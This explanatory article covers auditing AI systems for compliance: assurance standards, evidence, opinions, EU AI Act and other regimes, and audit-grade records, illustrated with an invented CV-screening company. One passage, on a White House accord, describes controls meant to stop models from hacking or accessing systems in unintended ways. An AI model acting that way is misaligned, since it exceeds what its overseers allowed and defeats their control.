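# Auditing AI systems for regulatory compliance: documentation, verification and professional standards

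## What is an audit of an AI system, and what does an auditor's conclusion mean?

In an audit of an AI system, an outside party examines the system, or the company behind it, and states a conclusion on whether it meets a law, a standard or the company's own published commitments. Buyers, insurers and regulators want such conclusions because they can rarely inspect an AI product themselves, and the company that sells it benefits from a favorable answer.

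Most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from accountants. The main reference is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a general standard for checking statements about anything other than past financial results. Its publisher, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), writes rules that accountants follow internationally. Accountants tend to keep the word "audit" for financial statements and call the wider activity an "assurance engagement", while people who work on AI mostly say "audit" for all of it.

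### The parties, and a company with three claims

Every audit has at least three parties: the auditee, which is the company whose system, records or practices are examined; the auditor; and the people who rely on the auditor's report. According to *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, an engagement counts as assurance only if someone other than the party responsible for the information will use the report. That person may work in the same organisation, as when a board wants a check on its managers. The auditee often hires the auditor, but a legislature or a customer may do so instead.

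Take an invented company that sells a CV-screening system. Employers feed it job applications, the system scores each one, and recruiters read only the CVs near the top. The company is the auditee, and the employers who buy the system rely on the report. So, less directly, do the applicants. In its sales material the company makes three claims:

1. It tested every release of the system for bias before customers received it (a process).
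2. Over the past year the system shortlisted women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men (a measured result).
3. The system never marks an applicant down because of ethnicity (the absence of a behaviour).

### From subject matter to conclusion

An auditor starts with a defined subject matter, here the year's releases and the testing that came before each. The auditor then needs criteria, which are the rules or benchmarks for assessing that subject matter. For the first claim, these could be the company's own testing policy, provided it names the groups to compare and the result that blocks a release. The auditor uses test logs and release records as evidence, and concludes whether the claim is accurate when judged against the policy.

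Good criteria are hard to find. The IAASB wants them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent answers. "Our system is fair" does not meet that standard. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found racial disparities in how often it wrongly flagged people as future reoffenders, and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Later tests with auditing software supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.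 More data would not have settled the argument, because the two sides were using different criteria.

### What an audit is not

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. A model evaluation might show that the CV-screening system agrees with experienced recruiters 87% of the time. The evaluator may not have considered whether 87% is good enough or whether customers use the version that was tested, but a compliance auditor has to answer both questions.

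Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to make it misbehave. Brundage and colleagues list it among an auditor's methods. It is useful, but finding no faults does not show that the system complies, and any fault found must be compared with a criterion to establish a breach.

A certification is a formal decision that a product or a way of managing it meets a standard. It is normally based on an audit, though the customer may see only a certificate or a logo. Auditors who work under ISAE 3000 must make a written report readily available alongside any symbol they use to report their conclusion.

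Internal auditors are the company's own staff and usually have the most access. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams have full access to a model and its training, while outside researchers can typically only send inputs and study the outputs. Outsiders nevertheless find internal audits less credible. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, attribute this partly to differences in how organisations run these audits and partly to how rarely companies share the results. An external auditor may still use internal auditors' work after checking their objectivity, competence and methods.

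### Evidence, and why a signature is not enough

Financial auditors have a standard for evidence, ISA 500, and ISAE 3000 contains much the same ideas. The auditor needs sufficient and appropriate evidence. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. An auditor needs less evidence when its quality is higher, but more evidence does not necessarily make up for poor quality. A thousand screenshots picked out by the company may be weaker evidence than one log that the auditor pulled directly.

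Whether evidence is relevant depends on the direction of the test. An accountant who suspects that a firm has left debts out of its books won't find them by checking the recorded debts, and has to look at unpaid invoices and later payments instead. The same applies to the CV-screening company's first claim. If the auditor starts with the folder of bias tests and looks for the release that belongs to each, everything will match, and the auditor will miss any release that nobody tested. The auditor has to start with a list of releases from another source, such as customers' update notices, and look for the tests.

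IAASA gives some rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is, all of which have exceptions. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the audited company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is written rather than spoken. Internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff produce and keep them. Interviews help, but they are not ordinarily enough to show that a control works. Watching staff at work is also limited as evidence, because it covers only that moment and people may behave differently with an auditor in the room.

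Under these rules, a written representation, which is a statement signed by the auditee's management, is weak evidence. Auditors must still request one, but the IAASB says such statements "do not provide sufficient appropriate evidence on their own", and receiving one does not reduce the auditor's other work. A chief executive who signs a letter confirming that every release went through bias testing is only repeating the original claim, though the signature does establish responsibility for it. A refusal to sign would itself count as evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies at the leading edge. At the lowest level, the evidence about the organisation includes written representations and attestations about training. They warn that audits at the two lower levels can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch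 deliberate deception.

ISA 500 is under revision, and the IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on 5 August 2026. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. Comments are due by 15 December, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

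Once the evidence is in, the auditor has to tell readers how much confidence it supports. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level, and it takes the form of a positive opinion:

"In our opinion, the company complied, in all material respects, with its bias-testing policy."

Limited assurance is lower, and the sentence turns negative:

"On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company failed to comply, in all material respects, with its bias-testing policy."

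A limited-assurance conclusion rests on less work than a reasonable-assurance one, though a hurried reader could mistake one for the other. For limited assurance, the auditor may rely on interviews and comparisons of figures, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of controls. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from a level just more than inconsequential to one just short of reasonable assurance, and auditors do not ordinarily put a percentage on either. Two limited-assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and the reader has to check the auditor's summary of procedures to see what was done.

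Reasonable assurance also leaves some risk that the auditor's conclusion is wrong, because auditors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not use that as a reason to switch to a limited assurance engagement.

### Materiality and the kinds of opinion

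Both sample sentences contain the words "in all material respects". A departure from the criteria is material if it could reasonably affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. Suppose the CV-screening company shipped forty releases in the year and skipped the bias test on one. The omission would not be material if that release corrected a spelling mistake in a menu, but it probably would be if the release replaced the model that ranks candidates.

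Auditors have no formula for deciding whether a departure from the criteria is material. In an IAASB example, an organisation complied with nine provisions of a law and broke a tenth. The auditor reaches a conclusion by judging how important the tenth provision is and how it relates to the others. Several small departures can also be material when taken together. The auditor may need to do more work before accepting a test result close to the limit, such as a 9% error rate where the criteria allow 10%.

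If the auditor has adequate evidence and finds no material problems, the opinion is "unmodified", or clean. Otherwise the wording depends on what went wrong and how widespread it is. Accountants call a problem "pervasive" when it extends beyond particular aspects of the subject, affects a substantial part of it, or is fundamental to understanding it.

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
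|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified opinion: the claim holds "except for" the stated fault | Adverse opinion: the claim does not hold |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion: the claim holds "except for" the possible effects of the gap | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

If the company had lost its test logs for March, a qualified opinion might be enough. If half the releases had gone out untested, the opinion would be adverse. If the company refused to hand over any release records, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion or, where the law allows, resign. A disclaimer is not a finding that the company broke the rules, though a buyer might reasonably wonder why it withheld the records.

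### Design, operation and outcome

The meaning of an opinion also depends on whether it covers the design of a rule, its operation, or the outcome. Suppose the company requires an engineer to run a bias test and a manager to approve the result before each release. In an audit of the rule's design, the auditor judges whether it would catch a biased release if everyone followed it, and checks that it was in force on a given date. In an audit of its operation, the auditor takes releases from across a period, such as a year, and checks that each was tested and approved. This generally takes more evidence, and the conclusion applies only to that period. In an audit of outcome, the auditor examines what happened to the applicants.

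A clean opinion on a control's design and operation does not show that the outcome is good. The company's bias test might compare women with men on a fixed set of CVs for office jobs. Every release passes, the manager approves each one, and the auditor rightly finds that the control worked as described. But when a supermarket chain uses the system to hire warehouse staff, it marks down applicants over fifty, whom the test never covered, even though nobody has broken the rule. A good outcome does not prove that a control works either, since a company that skipped its tests may have been lucky.

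Brundage and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem, which they call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. This can happen when the auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier version runs elsewhere, such as a variant built for a single customer. It can also happen through configuration drift, where the model stays the same but the filters, instructions or tools around it change. For example, an employer who raises the CV-screening system's cut-off score from 60 to 80 changes who gets an interview, but the company has no new release to test.

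### Why the three claims get harder to verify

The claim about testing is the easiest of the three to verify because it concerns a finite list of past events. With forty releases, the auditor can check every one. The auditor still has to confirm that the list is complete, that the records are genuine, and that what the company calls a bias test does test for bias.

The calculation for the shortlisting claim is simple. If 3,000 of 10,000 men (30%) and 2,000 of 8,000 women (25%) were shortlisted, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The inputs are harder to settle. Some applicants will not have stated their sex. "Shortlisted" might mean scoring above the cut-off or having a recruiter open the CV. The pooled ratio can also be 0.83 when one employer's ratio is 0.6. The auditor has to resolve these points and obtain the underlying data before the recalculation means much.

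The claim about ethnicity covers every CV the system could ever receive, so testing could refute it with one counterexample but could never confirm it. The criterion is also ambiguous. A name, a postcode or a school can stand in for ethnicity, so the auditor has to decide what "because of" means before testing. An auditor would probably decline to give reasonable assurance on the word "never" and offer to examine the narrower claim that, on a stated date, average scores differed by no more than one point across a stated set of paired CVs identical except for the applicant's name. ISAE 3000 permits an engagement on only the part of a subject for which suitable criteria exist, and the auditor may then need to state that the report does not cover the whole. A buyer who sees only the words "independently audited" next to the original claim would not know that the audit covered only part of it.

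## Which laws and agreements call for outside audits of AI, and what do they measure against?

Few laws require AI companies to hire an outside auditor. The European Union's AI Act lets most companies with high-risk systems assess themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires a yearly independent audit. So does a New York City law on hiring tools, though its criteria are very different. California and New York State laws require disclosure from frontier AI developers but no audit. In September 2026, six large AI companies promised at the White House to work with external auditors, but the promise is voluntary and does not specify what the auditors will measure.

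| Regime | Auditee and examiner | Criteria | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex VI | Most providers of high-risk systems examine themselves | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Some providers of biometric systems; a notified body | The same requirements | Before sale; a certificate lasts up to four years | The provider and authorities |
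| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models; external evaluators | Risk levels that the signatory sets | With each new model, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines; an independent auditor | Legal duties and voluntary commitments | Yearly | Regulators and the public |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers' automated hiring tools; an independent auditor | A set calculation with no pass mark | Within the year before use | The public, in summary |
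| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No audit duty | None for an auditor | Never | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Six signatories; an external auditor or evaluator | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |

### The EU AI Act: self-assessment for most high-risk systems

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, in areas listed in Annex III such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

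The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two procedures for the uses in Annex III. One is internal control, under Annex VI, in which the provider makes all the checks itself, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* shows. The provider verifies that its quality-management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system in line with that documentation.

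The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which must state that the system meets the requirements, according to the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider takes responsibility for compliance by signing it, keeps it for ten years and gives authorities a copy on request. The declaration is close to what auditors call a written representation. The company faces penalties if it is false, but nobody outside the company has to check it before the system goes on sale.

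The other procedure, under Annex VII, involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess conformity. The notified body assesses the quality-management system and the technical documentation. It has a legal right to see training data and, in limited cases, the model. Its certificate for an Annex III system can last up to four years, but the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the fault in time. The provider can choose any notified body, so it might look for a lenient one. As a partial safeguard, each body must inform the others when it refuses or withdraws a certificate.

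Only biometric systems can fall under Annex VII, but a provider that has fully applied the relevant European standards may choose internal control under Annex VI instead. Providers of all other systems listed in Annex III follow Annex VI, which involves no notified body. That includes the CV-screening system, because Annex III covers software that filters job applications.

According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with AI, and the risks were of a different kind. The Commission can move more uses under Annex VII later, but it must first consider how well companies' self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

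The law governing a regulated product also sets the assessment procedure for the AI inside it, and that procedure may already involve a notified body. The amended Act clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because the product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component.

A buyer can partly tell which procedure was used by looking at the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The CV-screening system's mark would have no number.

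Neither procedure requires yearly reassessment. A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but not when a learning system changes in ways the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. Under Annex VI, the CV-screening company must judge for itself whether each release is a substantial modification, which a new ranking model might well be and a corrected menu would not.

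As of December 2026, none of these assessments is compulsory. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* attributes the delay to the need for time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished. The Omnibus also eases the shortage of assessors by letting certain notified bodies already designated under product law assess high-risk AI for a transitional period while they wait for designation under the AI Act.

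### European standards for the AI Act

The Act's requirements are general, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing more detailed standards. The European Commission reviews each finished standard and may list it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the listing gives a presumption of conformity, which means that a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise.

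This work ran late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. A standard can therefore be published with known objections unresolved, although the organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

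According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286:2026 (drafted as prEN 18286) was adopted on 12 July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, following a Commission decision. A company can use it for the first of the Annex VI checks, and an outside auditor can use it as criteria for assessing quality-management systems.

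EN 18286 covers how the company manages its work. Companies need other standards for the system itself, and at least one of these is unfinished. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* lists the draft standard on AI cybersecurity at the enquiry stage in May 2026 and forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. Delays matter most to biometrics companies, which can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for the requirements on the system. If neither exists by December 2027, these companies will have to use the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body.

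### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It classifies the most capable ones as posing "systemic risk", and presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models for dangerous capabilities and other serious risks, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators.

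The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own staff. A signatory doesn't need independent evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

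This is closer to evaluation than to a compliance audit. The outside testers measure what the model can do, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using levels set in its own safety framework. The Code does not require the testers to give an opinion on whether the company has complied with the Act. The commitment binds only companies that signed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025 and xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused.

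### Two laws that require a yearly audit

The EU's Digital Services Act mainly covers illegal content and the risks of large platforms, but much of what it regulates is AI, including systems that recommend or remove posts. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks whether they have complied with the Act's duties and with any commitments they have made under EU codes of conduct.

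Article 37 requires auditing firms to be independent of the platforms they audit. A firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

A delegated regulation adopted by the Commission in October 2023 sets out the detailed rules and requires auditors to give reasonable assurance. Their conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations. The platform must also publish the report, including the opinion and the reasoning behind it, within three months of receiving it,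 with confidential parts removed.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the previous year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. An auditor is not independent if they helped develop or distribute the tool, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

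The criteria are unusual because the city requires the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but sets no minimum result. If the CV-screening system shortlisted women at half the rate for men, a customer in New York could publish that figure and still comply with Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would apply. The law also does not cover age or disability, so the audit would not show that the system marked down warehouse applicants over fifty.

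### Frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days.

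California's SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

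New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version she agreed with legislators largely follows SB 53, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it does not require an independent audit.

Both laws could still help an auditor. Once a developer has published a framework and must by law follow it, the auditor can use it as criteria, as with the CV-screening company's testing policy. How useful the framework is for this depends on how specific the developer makes it.

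Congress has not passed a law requiring outside audits of AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which would be a government evaluation rather than a private audit. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that Congress was at an impasse, that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and that state legislatures were concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions.

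### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's alternative to legislation is an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, hosts the text. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four commitments:

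1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
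4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

The agreement creates no new legal requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. He also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which named no members.

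The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the government's AI task force. By then, SpaceX had replaced xAI in the list of companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

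The companies have to hire an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who signs a contract in December may be agreeing to measure a company against standards the company hasn't written yet. This could still work if the auditor spends January reviewing drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking their own work.

The auditor's task has also changed. The Accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An audit of controls covers a defined set of procedures and ends in a conclusion.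 Monitoring safety sounds continuous and much broader, and it would be hard to tell when an auditor had done enough.

The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), the head of an assessment firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the gap is clear from the four commitments themselves. The commitments do not provide for publishing the audits either, so customers may learn only that an audit took place.

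Evaluators and one signatory have proposed their own definitions. More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that appeared 11 days before the Accord. They want evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on the findings. Evaluators would also keep full editorial control and be open about their methods and the access they had.

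Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. These are one company's choices, and another signatory could use a different definition, or none, and still comply with the Accord.

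### The problem of suitable criteria

Even a fully independent auditor needs criteria to measure against. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, and one test of suitability is whether different auditors would reach consistent answers using them.

Local Law 144 comes close to meeting that test. Two auditors with the same applicant data and the same rules for missing entries will calculate the same ratio. They might disagree about whether the tool is fair, but the law does not require them to judge that. An employer could add a pass mark, such as the four-fifths threshold in the CV-screening company's sales material, and the auditors would still agree on the result.

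Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Two auditors can agree on how accurate a system is and still disagree on whether that level is appropriate, without either making a mistake. Suppose both have confirmed that the CV-screening system agrees with experienced recruiters 87% of the time. One finds that recruiters agree with each other only 84% of the time and concludes that 87% is appropriate. The other compares the system with a rival product that reaches 93% and concludes that it is not.

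As in the COMPAS dispute, more testing cannot settle whether a figure of 87% is "appropriate", because the term does not separate compliance from non-compliance at that level. Without that separation, an auditor's conclusion cannot be wrong. The term might be clear enough at the extremes, since a system that ranked CVs at random would fail under any reading. But most products on the market probably fall in the wide range between, where an opinion that a system "complies in all material respects" would mostly reflect the auditor's own choice of benchmark. Nor could the auditor judge materiality, because an auditor who does not know where the line is cannot tell how serious a departure from it would be.

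This problem is harder under the Digital Services Act. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to minors or to public debate, and their auditors must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance. An auditor can confirm that a platform hides certain videos from children, but whether that is adequate depends on how much harm would have occurred otherwise and how much remaining harm is tolerable, and no agreed figure exists for either. The delegated regulation requires platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, so auditors can start from those. But unless the auditor challenges the benchmarks, a platform with easy targets will look better than one with demanding targets.

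Lawmakers have reasons to use vague terms rather than fixed numbers. The right error rate differs between a CV-screening system and a tumour detector, and a number fixed in 2024 could be out of date before the law applied. A company can also train a system to pass a known test without making it better. Financial auditors work with a vague term too when they give opinions on whether accounts present a "fair" picture. They can do so because accounting standards spell out in great detail how to value a building or record a sale, and AI has no comparable standards.

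Harmonised standards are meant to give auditors something to measure against under the AI Act, but they may do so only in part. EN 18286 can support an opinion on whether a company manages quality properly, for instance whether it sets accuracy targets and acts when a release misses them, but it does not set the targets. Under the Act, the Commission is to encourage the development of accuracy benchmarks. Until those exist, an auditor's best option is to answer a narrower question. Providers have to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an auditor could give a firm opinion that the system reached the declared 87% on a stated set of CVs, though the buyer would still have to decide whether 87% is good enough.

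The same approach would work for the White House Accord. An auditor can use "operating as intended" as a criterion once a company has written down what it intends, in enough detail for an outsider to recognise a failure. If the document requires staff to review every monitoring alert within 24 hours, an auditor can check the times on a sample of alerts, but if it requires "timely" review, the auditor has to ask the company what it meant. In both cases, a company that sets undemanding controls will find it easy to pass, because the external auditor's task under the Accord is to assess whether the controls work as the company planned.

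## What makes documentation good enough for an auditor to rely on?

No law or auditing standard defines "audit-grade" documentation, but accounting standards, guidance for banks and the EU AI Act each supply part of a definition. The parts are fairly consistent. Taken together, they make documentation audit-grade if an outside expert can use it to test a claim without relying on the auditee's word. An untidy log file may therefore be more useful to an auditor than a long, polished description of the system.

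Many AI companies keep poor records. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to treat documentation as time-consuming and optional, because the industry moves fast and people work on several projects at once. Rules on what to record are also vaguer than in healthcare, and regulators enforce them less strictly. Verma and colleagues also distinguish auditability from explainability. The CV-screening company, for example, may have excellent records of every bias test even if it can't explain why its model ranks one applicant above another.

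### The company's records and the auditor's own

An audit involves two sets of records. The auditee's records, such as release registers, test logs and approvals, are evidence. The auditor's working papers describe what the auditor did with that evidence.

Accounting's best-known test of documentation, from ISA 230, applies only to the auditor's own working papers. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), requires auditors to record their work in enough detail for an "experienced auditor" with no previous connection to the audit to understand the procedures, the results and the main judgements. The papers must identify the items tested, who did and reviewed the work, and when. For a sample of shipping reports, the auditor might record the number of the first report and the interval between picks, so that someone else could pull the same ones. If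 information conflicts with the auditor's final conclusion on an important point, the papers must explain how the auditor dealt with it.

Good working papers cannot make up for bad company records. Suppose the CV-screening company's auditor writes a flawless note of an interview on 4 February, in which the head of engineering said the team had tested all forty releases. An experienced auditor reading the note would understand exactly what happened, but would also see that the conclusion rests on one conversation.

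Financial auditing has a separate rule for information that comes from the company being audited. The PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets it out in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. The auditor must test whether the information is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so, and must judge whether it is "sufficiently precise and detailed" for the audit. Professional firms often fall short of this. Weak testing of company information and other data, or of the controls over them, accounted for 17% of the deficiencies that US inspectors identified in their 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles.

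### Documentation that a stranger can understand

Banks use statistical models to set prices and estimate losses. For fifteen years, US regulators asked them to document each model in enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. This guidance appears in OCC (2011), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which has the same text as SR 11-7, a better-known letter from the US central bank.

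The 2011 guidance also called for an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired, with the names of the people responsible and the dates of validation. Any variant that needed its own validation got a separate entry. The regulators warned that developers, who know their models well, "may not appreciate" the value of documentation, and told banks to give them incentives to write it.

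The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has two sentences on documentation. In 2011 the regulators wrote that model risk management would be "ineffective" without adequate documentation, but they now write that documentation "helps to support" it, and they have dropped the test about unfamiliar parties. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the new guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so banks have to work out their own controls for those.

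Auditors can still use the 2011 test, but it covers only whether a document makes a system understandable, and an understandable document can be wrong. A stranger who reads that the CV-screening company "runs a bias test on each release against a fixed set of CVs" will understand the sentence but have no way to find out whether it is true. Auditors therefore also need the accountants' rule, which requires records precise and complete enough to test.

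### Seven properties of audit-grade records

Together, these sources and the AI Act suggest seven properties. The table shows how the CV-screening company's records might pass or fail on each.

| Property | A record that passes | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a specific claim | "Release 31: women's shortlisting rate was 0.85 of men's; minimum 0.80" | "Release 31 performed well on fairness" |
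| Tied to an exact version | A test report that identifies the model file, the test data and the cut-off score | "Tested on the latest model" |
| Made at the time | A log that the test program wrote as it ran | A list of test dates that staff compiled the week before the audit |
| Attributable | A named engineer ran the test and a named manager approved it | "Approved by the product team" |
| Complete | A register of releases that matches an independent deployment log | A folder of test reports |
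| Reproducible | A stored script, dataset and model that give 0.85 again | A slide with a bar chart |
| Retained | March's test log, still readable the following February | A link to a file that someone has deleted |

The need for a specific claim is clearest in work on robustness, a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim has to name the system, the acceptable behaviour and the conditions before anyone can judge the evidence for it. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a minimum accuracy when pictures contain a stated amount of noise, and passing that test would not show that it can also handle fog.

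Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. The record of the 0.80 minimum therefore needs to be dated before the test, because otherwise the company could have chosen that minimum after seeing the result.

Recording the exact version matters more in AI than in bookkeeping, because an invoice stays the same once filed, but engineers may retrain a model several times under one product name. A common solution is to identify each version by its hash, a short code calculated from the model file that will be different if anyone alters the file. The record should also include anything else that affects the result, such as the cut-off score.

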